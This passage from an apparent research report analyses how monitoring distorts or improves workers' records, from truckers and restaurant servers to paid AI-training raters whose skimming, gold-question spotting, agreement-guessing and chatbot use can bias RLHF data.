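The pause button might also have skewed the data unintentionally. Meta offered it for sensitive tasks, so the missing half-hours would disproportionately involve immigration forms, bank details and the like. An agent trained on the rest would have fewer examples of the tasks where a mistake does the most harm. If employees paused whenever they felt like it, Meta couldn't tell from the gaps which kinds of work were missing.

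### Refusing is different from corrupting

Everyone who turned down the $10 withheld their data from the AI rather than giving it false data, a difference that matters a great deal to whoever trains the system.

Suppose a company asks ten support agents to write down how to fix a common printer fault. If three refuse, the company has seven good accounts and knows that three are missing. It can offer more money or ask somebody else. If three deliberately describe the wrong fix, the company has ten accounts that look equally good, and it can find the bad ones only by testing them. An agent who writes only "resolved" falls between refusing and misleading the company, because her note is true and her record looks complete, but it doesn't explain how she fixed the fault.

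Refusal can still distort what an AI learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out in *Opting In?* that people who consent to AI training may differ systematically from those who don't. Suppose a company has two expert agents who solve 90% of their calls and eight others who solve 60%, for an average of 66%. If both experts refuse to share their recordings, the average in the training data falls to 60%, and the data has no examples of how the hardest calls get solved. The Harvard Business School AI Institute suggests that the employees whose expertise a company most needs may be the most aware of what they give up by sharing it, which would make this kind of loss common.

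Surveys in which employees admit to "sabotaging" AI often blur these differences. If a survey counts people who ignore a chatbot or skip a training course together with people who feed an AI bad answers, the total can't show how much training data is false. A company that sells help with AI adoption also benefits from an alarming figure, and a union has its own reasons to show that workers are unhappy. The American union CWA reports that 36% of the US data workers it surveyed believe they are training AI to replace their own jobs. That belief could motivate sabotage, but the figure doesn't measure how many workers have done it.

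The 2025 experiment came closest to asking carefully about spoiled work. It asked people whether they would do better, worse or the same work under monitoring. Learning that the records could train an AI raised the share who chose "worse" by only 0.2 percentage points. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise of two or three points, and the question didn't mention falsifying anything. But the same people were noticeably less willing to write documentation, so the video did change their answers when the choice was simply to share less.

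## When does monitoring distort the record, and when does it improve the work?

Counting queries led MedTech's staff to fill a log with junk, while software that flagged theft led waiters in American restaurants to sell more. Both groups were responding to a record that somebody had started to check. The results differed because the groups differed in how easily they could change the record without doing the work, and in what else they could do to earn money.

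### A score made of work and gaming

Say that a worker's score is the sum of her real work $a$ and her gaming $g$, and that her employer pays $b$ for each point. Both kinds of effort get harder the more she does. Real work costs her $a^2/2$ and gaming costs her $g^2/(2m)$, where $m$ is how easily she can game. She chooses the amounts that maximise

$$b(a+g) - \frac{a^2}{2} - \frac{g^2}{2m}$$

She adds real work until the effort of another unit offsets the pay for it, at $a = b$. By the same reasoning, she stops gaming at $g = mb$, so her score is $b(1+m)$.

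Take two workers, one who can't game at all ($m = 0$) and one who finds it as easy as working ($m = 1$).

| Pay per point | Real work by each | Score of the worker who can't game | Score of the worker who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The two do equal work at every rate of pay, but one always scores twice as high as the other. Raising the pay increases both real work and gaming, so a manager who says the incentive works and a sceptic who says people game it can both be right.

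An employer should pay less for a score that is easier to game. Suppose each unit of real work is worth 1. The best pay rate for the worker who can't game the score is then 1. At that rate, the worker who can game it also produces work worth 1, but she puts effort worth 0.5 into the work and another 0.5 into gaming, so there is no net gain. The best rate for her is 0.5. In general, the best rate is $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ measures how easily the worker can game the score.

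### Tasks that nobody counts

This model treats gaming as something a worker does on top of her job, but her attention is limited. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from the fact that most jobs involve several tasks, and that paying more for one draws effort away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

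When a teacher drops essay writing to focus on the basic skills being tested, her pupils do get better at those skills and the scores correctly reflect it, so she isn't gaming the test. A South Carolina teacher did game a state test in 1989 by giving her classes the answers. An investigator could catch that by testing the pupils again, but a second test of basic skills wouldn't reveal that the first teacher's pupils had stopped writing essays.

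Holmstrom and Milgrom show that there is less reason to reward one task when the competing tasks are harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when one task can be measured well and objectively. This presumably works only if people do a decent job without a bonus, as many teachers do. They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a steadier wage.

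American truckers provide a large test of the theory. From December 2017, federal rules required nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic device that logs the driver's hours and is harder to falsify than a paper logbook. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared the small carriers that had to install the devices with eight large carriers that had installed them years earlier. The study used four million roadside inspections and 20 months of crash records, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on working hours, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely.

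Limits on driving hours give truckers a reason to speed. A driver with 540 miles to go and nine legal hours left has to average 60 miles an hour. With a paper log, he could drive at 50 for almost eleven hours and write down nine. An electronic log records his hours accurately, but it doesn't record the risk he takes to stay within them. If a company trained a model on these logs to predict journey times, its predictions would be accurate for trucks that speed.

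The Department of Transportation had expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes a year. Crashes among small carriers didn't fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reports a 9% rise for carriers with two to 20 trucks. Eight large carriers are an imperfect comparison, because changes in the roads or the freight market may have affected small firms more. Such changes would explain the crashes better than the violations, though. To explain the violations, they would have to make the same drivers more careful about their hours and less careful about their speed.

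### When the next best option is good work

Restaurants had the opposite experience. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five American chains that installed Restaurant Guard, software that sends managers a weekly report on the most blatant thefts by their servers. For example, a server might pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale. The supplier installed the software in stages, on its own schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting.

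Detected theft fell by $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%, while weekly revenue rose by more than 100 times that amount, $2,975, or about 7%. Servers who could no longer steal may have tried harder to sell drinks and earn tips. Alternatively, the software may have stopped far more theft than it could detect, which would have benefited the owners without any extra selling. Credit card tips, which are hard to misreport, rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 14.8% of the bill. This suggests better service and is hard to explain by a fall in theft alone, though both changes could have contributed to the revenue.

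Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) attributed the improvement mainly to changes in how people worked rather than to replacing dishonest staff.

In both industries, monitoring blocked one way to make money, and workers turned to the next best one. A trucker who earns more by covering more miles drives faster, and a server who relies on tips looks after customers. To predict the side effects of a check, an employer needs to ask how workers can still make money once it is in place.

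### Badges that record hand-washing

Some monitoring works because faking the signal saves little effort. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) followed 71 hospital units as they introduced badges that recorded when each caregiver used a hand-sanitiser dispenser. To fake a hand-wash, a caregiver has to walk to the dispenser and trigger it, and by then they have sanitiser on their hand and only need to rub it in.

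The hospital units started using the badges at different times, which helps to separate the badges' effect from general trends. The data cover more than 20 million occasions when someone was supposed to clean their hands. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that dispenser use rose from about 28 to 46 times per bed per day. Workers without badges didn't change their habits, and units with stronger norms about hand hygiene improved more.

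Hand-washing kept rising until the 20th month and then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, still much higher than before the badges. In nine units that stopped monitoring individuals, hand-washing dropped below its level before monitoring began. The researchers suggest that years of external pressure had weakened people's own motivation. But those nine units weren't a random sample, and a hospital that abandons its badges may also be neglecting hygiene in other ways.

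The decline is as important as the rise for anyone learning from such records. A model trained on the first 20 months would learn that caregivers steadily improve under monitoring, and one trained on the next 16 would learn the opposite.

### Watched by a person or a machine

The call-centre experiment with disguised feedback showed that people collected less money when they believed an AI was reviewing their calls. Schlund and Zitek (2024) found a similar effect in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, in which people brainstormed ideas for a theme park over video. A research assistant watched some of them, and an account called "AI Technology Feed" appeared to watch the others. Partway through, both told the participants that they weren't producing enough. Participants then worked alone, and those with the AI watcher averaged 6.1 ideas, compared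 with 8.4 for those with the human. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the two kinds of monitoring more alike, the averages were 6.2 and 7.7.

Neither experiment had a group that nobody watched, so we can't tell whether the AI discouraged people or the human spurred them on. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) included people who worked without control. Its 244 workers, mostly students, dragged sliders to the middle of a line for 90 seconds at a time and earned money for each one they placed correctly. In some rounds, they earned nothing unless they reached a minimum. Either a human partner decided whether to impose the minimum, or an algorithm decided by what was effectively a coin toss. The table shows how many more sliders workers placed than those whose human partner imposed no minimum.

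| Who decided | No minimum | Minimum imposed |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 0 | +2.4 |
| Algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling conclude that control by a human improves performance while control by an algorithm has no effect, but the difference between these two effects is of borderline statistical significance. The table could also mean that workers do worse when a human leaves them alone, since three of the four groups did about equally well and only the workers whose human partner didn't impose the minimum did worse. Perhaps they relaxed a little because a person had chosen not to control them. The human partners also chose when to impose the minimum, so only the algorithm's row compares randomly assigned groups.

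Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite three reviews of earlier research, which found that automated monitoring increased stress but didn't consistently improve performance. These findings are compatible with the results from hospitals and restaurants, where the software checked a specific act that everyone agreed was right or wrong, because the reviews average over many kinds of work without such agreement.

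The purpose of monitoring may matter more than whether an algorithm or a person does it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre, and some read that an algorithm would analyse their calls. On a seven-point scale, their intention to quit averaged 5.2 if the purpose was to evaluate them and 4.3 if it was to help them improve. Replacing the algorithm with a human evaluator made a difference of only 0.3. The job was imaginary, but the results suggest that an employer can keep its software and reduce resistance by changing what the monitoring is for.

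### When good work raises the target

The workers discussed so far responded to current rewards. Many employers also use current results to set future targets, which gives workers a reason to hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*.

Suppose a salesperson earns $1 for every unit she sells above her monthly target. The target starts at 100, she can comfortably sell 120, and each month's sales become the next month's target. If she sells 120 every month for a year, she earns $20 in January and nothing afterwards. If she sells 100 a month through November and 120 in December, she also earns $20, but sells 220 fewer units. If the target stayed at 100, she would earn $240 by selling 120 every month, so she would have no reason to hold back.

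This makes the DeskSales staff's decision to save sales for the next quarter look sensible. It also makes the data misleading even when every entry is accurate, because a salesperson appears able to sell only 100 units for most of the year. The effect is weaker for people who don't expect to stay, because they don't expect to face next year's target.

*Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, such as that of an investor who watches a company's noisy results and decides when to pull out. The founder knows how good the company is and can secretly inflate the results at a cost. In the model, the results often spike just before the investor pulls out, presumably because founders inflate them most when they fear the investor is about to leave. As both sides become extremely patient, the investor ends up learning nothing useful from the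 results. Even years of data on a person don't guarantee an accurate picture if that person had reason to manage the data throughout.

### How much weight a gamed signal deserves

A company that expects applicants to game a test can allow for it by raising the pass mark. Suppose it hires anyone who scores at least 70, the job is worth $10 to each applicant, and faking a point costs $1. Anyone with an honest score of at least 60 will get in. If the company raises the pass mark to 80, only people with an honest score of at least 70 will find it worth reaching. The company hires the right people again, but an applicant with an honest score of 72 now has to spend $8 on faking.

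Computer scientists study such problems under the name *strategic classification*. The trick with the pass mark fails when some people can fake points more cheaply than others. An applicant who can fake points for 50 cents each can get in with an honest score of 62, while one who has to pay $2 a point can't afford to get in with an honest 74.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how much weight a decision-maker should put on a signal in this situation. In their model, a person's score is

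$$\text{score} = \text{honest score} + w \times \text{gaming ability}$$

where $w$ is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the score. The more the score counts, the more people inflate it. In their main example, honest scores and gaming ability vary equally and independently. The table gives the average squared error of the resulting estimates, calculated from their formula on the assumption that the company subtracts the average amount of gaming.

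| How the company treats the score | Weight | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and guesses the average for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Trusts it as if nobody will game | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refits the weight to new data until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Chooses the best weight, allowing for how people will react | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. Refitting the weight given to the score recovers most of the loss. Setting the weight below the refitted value helps a little more, because it reduces gaming and so improves the data.

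The lowest weight, 0.59, is also hard to stick to. Once the company uses it, people game less, and a weight of 0.74 then fits the new data best. If the company switches to 0.74, people game more again. Software that automatically refits the weight to the latest data would drift back to 0.68 without anyone deciding to change it.

Frankel and Kartik's result depends on people differing in how much they game the measure, which hides who is good. If everyone gamed it to the same extent, the company could subtract the effect and its estimates would not suffer. A company that also wants more effort may prefer a higher weight, since some of what it calls gaming, such as studying hard for a test, may be useful to it.

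AI can also make it easier to game performance measures. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which people can improve their results through creative effort, which helps experts more, or through routine effort, which AI makes easier for everyone. Once the AI is good enough, everybody relies on it and nobody can tell from the results who is an expert. The researchers also examined nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Stronger contestants used noticeably more creative techniques than weaker contestants, but about the same number of routine techniques.

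Those competitions took place before ChatGPT, so they show only that results were informative when AI was weak. The collapse is still a prediction. Qiu and colleagues recommend bigger prizes for the best performers to encourage creative effort, the opposite of Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. This advice suits contests whose results still depend partly on creativity, because if routine effort alone can win, a bigger prize only encourages more routine effort.

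### When distortion grows

In the score model, gaming equals $mb$, so it grows with the stakes and with how cheaply people can game. Checks work against it. If a check catches each faked point with probability $q$, cancels the pay for it and adds a fine $F$, gaming falls to

$$g = m\,\bigl(b - q(b+F)\bigr)$$

or to zero if the bracket is negative. With $m = 1$, $b = 1$ and a fine of 3, catching one faked point in ten cuts gaming from 1 to 0.6, and catching one in four eliminates it. Real work stays at 1 throughout, whereas a cut in pay would have reduced it too. The trucking data fit this. The worst violations of the hours limits fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than half once inspectors enforced it strictly, according to MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

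The calculation assumes that the check never punishes honest work. If it wrongly flags one honest point in ten and imposes the same fine, real work also falls from 1 to 0.6. Amazon's pickers had this problem when a broken conveyor counted against them.

People also need some idea of the rule. Secrecy makes gaming harder, but a nurse who doesn't know that the hospital counts hand-washing has no new reason to wash her hands. Secrecy also doesn't prevent distortion, since the ride-hailing drivers gave passengers pre-emptive bad ratings on a guess. Repeated use lets people test their guesses and get faster at gaming, which raises $m$ over time. It also gives them reasons to hold back, because of the ratchet.

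Coordination matters only when the outcome depends on what many people do. The drivers at Reagan National had to act together to create a surge, but an Amazon picker can log out alone to avoid a long route.

### What this predicts for raters and users

A rater may need to pass checks to keep her work, while a user usually gets nothing from a click except its effect on the product. The six conditions therefore lead to different predictions for raters and users.

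| Condition | Paid raters | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Those who live on the income and could lose it adapt most | Most people barely adapt, but those who sell or publish through the system do |
| A known rule | When the company changes its instructions or scoring, ratings shift even though opinions haven't | People adapt more when they quickly see what a click does than when it might train a model months later |
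| Cheap gaming | Raters skim long answers and judge them by length or tone, or get a chatbot to do the work | Clicks and ratings are less reliable than signals that cost time or money, such as months of use |
| Weak checks | Quality is highest on tasks that raters recognise as checks and lowest where no correct answer exists | False feedback stays in the data unless its volume looks odd |
| Repeated use | Experienced raters know more shortcuts, and work slowly if fast work would reduce the time allowed per task | Regular users shape their feedback more than occasional visitors |
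| Ability to coordinate | Raters in the same group chat make similar choices on unclear cases | Campaigns are rare, but can be large on a subject people care about |

The evidence on hospitals and restaurants also supports a more optimistic prediction. Checking raters with *gold questions*, tasks with known answers mixed in with the ordinary ones, should improve their ratings if careful work is their next best option, which is more likely if they are paid by the hour. Raters paid by the task resemble the truckers, and may take care over anything that looks like a gold question and rush the rest to make up the time. If the hospital badges are a guide, any improvement will fade unless someone keeps attending to it.

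Raters also differ from drivers and warehouse workers in ways that could make these predictions wrong. The biggest difference is that a rater's judgment is the product. When a stower scans ten identical books in a row, the record of her timing is wrong, but the books still end up on the shelf. If a rater picks an answer without reading it, the company has no separate result to inspect. It can easily measure her speed, or how often she agrees with other raters, so her own considered opinion becomes the neglected task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's sense. If she earns more by agreeing with others, she has a reason to guess what they will choose, and the reward model will learn what raters expect other raters to like.

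Deliberate manipulation is also less likely because a single rater has almost no influence over the model. If 1,000 raters are evenly split between two answers and one of them switches sides, the fitted gap between the scores changes by only 0.004. In the earlier example with answers of different lengths, raters who chose the longer one in a tenth of comparisons moved the gap by 0.20. When a pair gets only a vote or two, a single rater has more influence over that pair but still very little over the whole model. Skimming, however, benefits the rater directly. At 50 cents a comparison, a rater who reads carefully for five minutes earns $6 an hour, while one who skims for two minutes earns $15. We should therefore expect raters to skim much more often than they misreport their preferences to steer the model.

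Most raters also have no stake in the final model. A driver wants the surge he helps to create, but a rater who compares two recipes may never use the model and has no reason to prefer the worse one. The exceptions are people who care about the subject, such as a committed voter rating answers about an election, and people who believe they are training their own replacement, as many of the data workers in the CWA survey did. Users' incentives are more like the drivers' when a system adapts to them personally. A user who clicks "not interested" on a video she enjoyed, so that her feed won't fill up with similar ones, gets the whole benefit herself. If a company pools her click with millions of others to train a general model, she has as little influence as a single rater.

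Finally, judging honestly is sometimes as easy as judging carelessly. A rater sees at once when an answer is in the wrong language and gains nothing by choosing it, much as a nurse at the dispenser gains nothing by not rubbing her hands. The distortion should be worst when raters compare long answers of similar quality, because careful reading then takes the most time and a wrong choice is hard to prove.

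## How do paid raters respond to being timed, scored and checked?

A former rater on Outlier, a platform where freelancers produce training data for AI, described projects that allowed about five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. Some tasks also expired after a set time, such as an hour, and then paid nothing. The account appears in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews.

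### The rules raters work under

A union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so it probably overrepresents unhappy raters, but it is still useful for describing the rules. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an average estimated time for each task. Only 14% thought their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing, and 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. One former Outlier worker, who regained access after three months because a friendly manager intervened, suspected that software had flagged the account for no good reason.

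Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's online task marketplace Mechanical Turk, said platforms keep the reasons for suspensions vague to avoid helping scammers. Vague reasons may hinder scammers, but they also leave honest raters guessing what the software counts.

Many raters now do more than compare two answers. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature on people who produce AI training data. Some of them write checklists of what a good answer should contain, and others write "stumpers", requests that a model will fail. Several worked for Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies and has workers install a program called Insightful. According to Mercor's published rules, Insightful logs working time, takes a few screenshots an hour and records other signs of activity. Mercor can cut or reverse a worker's pay if it finds idle time or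 undisclosed use of AI, and can remove repeat offenders from projects.

In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, which owns Outlier, and announced them in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. The complaints allege that Outlier uses up to 19 trackers, which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026). Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

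### Five minutes for an essay

A time limit gives raters an incentive to rely on cues that let them decide before they finish reading. A rater can see at a glance which answer is longer or has neater headings, but she won't find a mistake in the sixth paragraph unless she reads that far.

There is good evidence that raters respond to cues such as length. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had people evaluate answers of deliberately varied quality, either by filling in an expert's checklist or by comparing two answers. The checklist took a median of 4.73 minutes and the comparison 1.92, yet the comparisons were better at identifying the higher-quality answers. However, the better answers also tended to be longer, and about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated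 with length.

So a quick judgment isn't necessarily a bad one. Length was a useful cue in that collection of answers, but it would stop being useful if a model learned to pad its answers. Neither study gave raters different time limits, so neither can show whether a limit makes them rely more on length. To find out, a company could randomly assign raters to two groups and give both the same pairs of answers, with a limit of two minutes for one group and ten for the other.

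Raters also respond by avoiding tasks. In the survey, more than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated time was too short, and 33% said they did so frequently every week. One rater at Telus, which supplies raters to Google, said he might get five minutes' pay to check a three-hour YouTube video. Skipping that video is honest, but it affects whose ratings the company gets.

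Suppose ten raters receive a pair of long answers. Four would read both carefully, and 75% of careful readers prefer the shorter answer. The other six would skim, and only 40% of skimmers prefer it. If all ten rate the pair, the expected share for the shorter answer is 54%. If the four careful readers skip the pair because they don't have enough time, the share falls to 40% and the longer answer wins, even though nobody has given a false rating.

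If a company discourages raters from skipping tasks, it gets ratings from people unqualified to give them. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised content they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. An answer about drug interactions could then get a good rating from someone who understood only its introduction.

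### Hidden hours and moving mice

Some raters do careful work and hide how long it took. Chris (a pseudonym), a television writer who worked for Mercor, told Dzieza that he saw people admit in the team's chat to exceeding the target time on a tricky task, and that they were gone the next day. Chris began switching off Insightful while he read instructions, and if he ran over the target, he stopped the timer and finished the task without pay.

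If a task pays $45 an hour and has a target of 3.5 hours, a worker who spends 5 hours on it but logs only 3.5 earns $157.50, or $31.50 for each hour worked. A manager who relies on the log might reasonably conclude that 3.5 hours is enough, or that three would be. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to said that time requirements shrank as projects went on. Unlogged hours may have contributed to this, though Mercor could also have been cutting costs.

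Hiding hours is the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts, but that effect is weak for people who don't expect to stay. Chris could have lost his project within a day, and if his colleagues were hiding hours too, anyone who logged them honestly would have looked slow. Mercor's examples of dishonest timekeeping all involve logging too many hours, which suggests that the company isn't looking for people who log too few.

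Chris's unpaid hours might improve a model trained on his writing. Only the time record is false, and a company that used that record to plan its next project would get less careful work, or more unpaid work, than it expected.

Brad Salomons describes almost the reverse in his blog post *digital boss* (2026). In late 2025 he started working for an unnamed AI-training platform whose software seemed to treat mouse movement as work. If his productivity score fell below 65%, he risked restricted access to tasks. He writes that he got into the habit of moving his mouse around the desk while he read and between typed sentences. He also stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos, because they lowered his score however well he did them.

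This is a single, unchecked testimony, and nobody has measured how common such behaviour is, but it illustrates the mechanism. If the score were the share of minutes with mouse or keyboard activity, a task with four minutes of reading and six of typing would score 60%, below the threshold. Moving the mouse while reading is gaming, but it probably does little harm to the rating. Avoiding reading tasks is task selection and may do more harm, because it leaves those tasks to people who spend too little time reading.

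### Guessing what colleagues will choose

Many rating tasks have no answer key, so companies check whether raters agree with one another. This can catch people who choose at random, but paying for agreement also rewards raters for guessing what most others will choose.

Imagine a rater who privately prefers answer A but expects 70% of her colleagues to choose B. The company pays her a 20-cent bonus if her choice matches that of one randomly selected colleague. Choosing A gives her a 30% chance of the bonus, worth 6 cents on average, while choosing B gives her a 70% chance, worth 14 cents. In general, if she expects a share $q$ to choose B, switching from A to B gains her

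$$\text{bonus} \times (2q-1)$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. Here honesty costs her 8 cents. If the company instead compares her with the majority of five colleagues who choose independently, B wins the majority about 84% of the time and honesty costs her 13 cents. Pooling more colleagues makes the comparison more reliable, and it also makes the favourite a safer bet.

Some raters will give up 8 cents to say what they think. Suppose 60% of raters really prefer B and some of the other 40% switch to B. The last column of the table gives the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers.

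| Raters who prefer A but choose B | Share choosing B | Chance that two raters agree | Fitted gap in favour of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 52% | 0.41 |
| Half | 80% | 68% | 1.39 |
| Three-quarters | 90% | 82% | 2.20 |

As agreement rises from 52% to 82%, the company loses most of the information about how many people prefer A, and the reward model treats a close comparison as if raters clearly preferred one option. The company may mistake the higher agreement for an improvement in its raters.

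A bonus for matching colleagues can also produce the wrong ranking. If 60% of raters prefer answer A but all raters expect their colleagues to choose B, perhaps because it is longer, those who want the bonus choose B. When B wins, they conclude that they judged their colleagues correctly.

Developers pay attention to how often raters agree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that OpenAI, in its earlier work, selected raters who agreed with one another at a high rate, 76%. Anthropic selected raters for writing skill and observed 63% agreement. Choosing people who agree raises agreement even if they all answer honestly, and the two companies' tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's raters were more accurate or were guessing the majority answer.

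Raters have a clear incentive to guess, but these figures don't measure how often they do. The closest evidence in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviews comes from a business expert on Outlier, who complained that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. Managers often discouraged appeals and told workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks, because "it's a numbers game". An expert in that position might start writing what a non-expert reviewer is likely to approve, though the interview doesn't show that this one did.

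### Spotting the test

Gold questions, which have known answers, give raters no reason to guess what colleagues think, provided those answers are correct. They are good at catching people who don't read at all, because someone who answers ten two-way gold questions by tossing a coin has only about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right.

Gold questions are less effective against a rater who can recognise them. Suppose she has 100 tasks, of which five are gold questions. Reading a task carefully takes five minutes and gives the right answer 90% of the time, while skimming takes two minutes and gives it 65% of the time. She recognises four of the five gold questions, perhaps because one answer is absurdly bad, reads those carefully and skims everything else.

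| | Reads everything carefully | Reads only the checks she recognises |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 500 minutes | 212 minutes |
| Expected score on gold questions | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the other 95 tasks | 90% | 65% |

With a pass mark of 80%, both ways of working would usually pass over many batches. The company would think it was buying ratings that are 85% accurate when they are 65% accurate. If she recognised none of the checks, her score would also fall to 65%, and the company would soon notice.

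These numbers are invented, and the survey shows only that such checks exist, not how raters respond to them. A Telus worker said his employer rated people weekly on quality-control tasks but trained them only for routine work. If the checks are also routine, even an honest rater's score is weak evidence of how well he handles complicated tasks. A company could test whether raters treat checks differently from other work by disguising some gold questions better than others and comparing how long raters spend on each kind.

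Bad gold questions also penalize careful raters. A worker at GlobalLogic, another supplier to Google, said the company expected 97% accuracy based on guidelines that didn't cover many of the responses she had to rate. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the checks, a rater with perfect judgment scores 95% and fails unless she learns to repeat some of the key's mistakes.

### Help from a chatbot

Raters can also save time by using AI to do the work. Mercor forbids undisclosed use of AI for substantive work. A company spokeswoman said some contractors had been caught using AI to critique the AI, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). Employees of data companies told Dzieza that screening out AI-written work was a constant battle.

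One of Dzieza's interviewees, a retail expert, had to write requests that a model couldn't handle. When her target time dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, she switched off Insightful and asked two chatbots how to make her prompt harder. She then asked another whether the prompt sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human. She would have looked like a fast worker in the log, and the AI company would have received a test of its model's weaknesses that other models had helped write.

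None of this shows how many workers currently use language models, because a company can count only the people it catches. In the best-known study, from 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. The study was small and covered one writing task on one platform, and both the models and the checks have changed since. It shows that the problem began soon after ChatGPT appeared, but it is weak evidence of how many professionals at Mercor do this in 2026.

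Raters who use a chatbot may even do better on the usual checks. A chatbot is fast and gets easy gold questions right, and two raters who ask the same one will usually agree with each other, which raises their agreement scores. But the company is paying for human judgments and could have bought the chatbot's much more cheaply, even if the chatbot's might be better than those of two tired people. If the chatbot has a bias, the same bias will appear in the work of raters who seem to be independent.

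### When the boss can see the AI advice

When companies want annotators to use AI, monitoring them can discourage it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports an image-sorting experiment that the economist David Almog ran with 450 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork in July 2025. The freelancers gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10 for about half an hour, and 30% of workers would get an offer to do it again for $20, based partly on a human resources specialist's assessment.

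The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy. For some randomly chosen workers, the specialist also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI, and those workers knew it. These workers switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers whose reliance on AI was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but these were no more accurate, and they were no better at deciding when to follow the AI.

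This result is striking because everyone knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate a worker would be on the same AI-assisted task, so following good advice was the best way to look accurate. Telling workers that the specialist had been told they had a strong track record didn't help either. Almog's evidence suggests that workers feared looking unsure of their own judgment, and the fear was realistic. When he rehired some of them to evaluate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they stood to earn more by choosing an accurate partner.

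The experiment is unusually good evidence that an extra signal can make annotation worse, because the company already had the measure it cared about. But the loss was modest, at 2.7 percentage points, and the images had correct answers that the AI often got right. If the question were which of two jokes is funnier, a company might prefer that raters rely on their own judgment instead of the AI's.

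### Answers without opinions

Raters' data can also be unreliable even when they aren't reacting to checks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no settled preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway.

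Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scoring in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared pairs of scores that one person had given to very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found inconsistencies in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help in dangerously overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to nearly the same request in different words.

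Gaming is a poor explanation for a rater scoring the same greeting 10 on one occasion and 100 on another. The inconsistency earns no bonus, and gaming should push answers in a consistent direction. Perhaps the rater had no idea what makes one greeting better than another and put the slider anywhere.

The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored identical material inconsistently. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference, and 14 to preferences made up on the spot from whatever seemed relevant at the time. For instance, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

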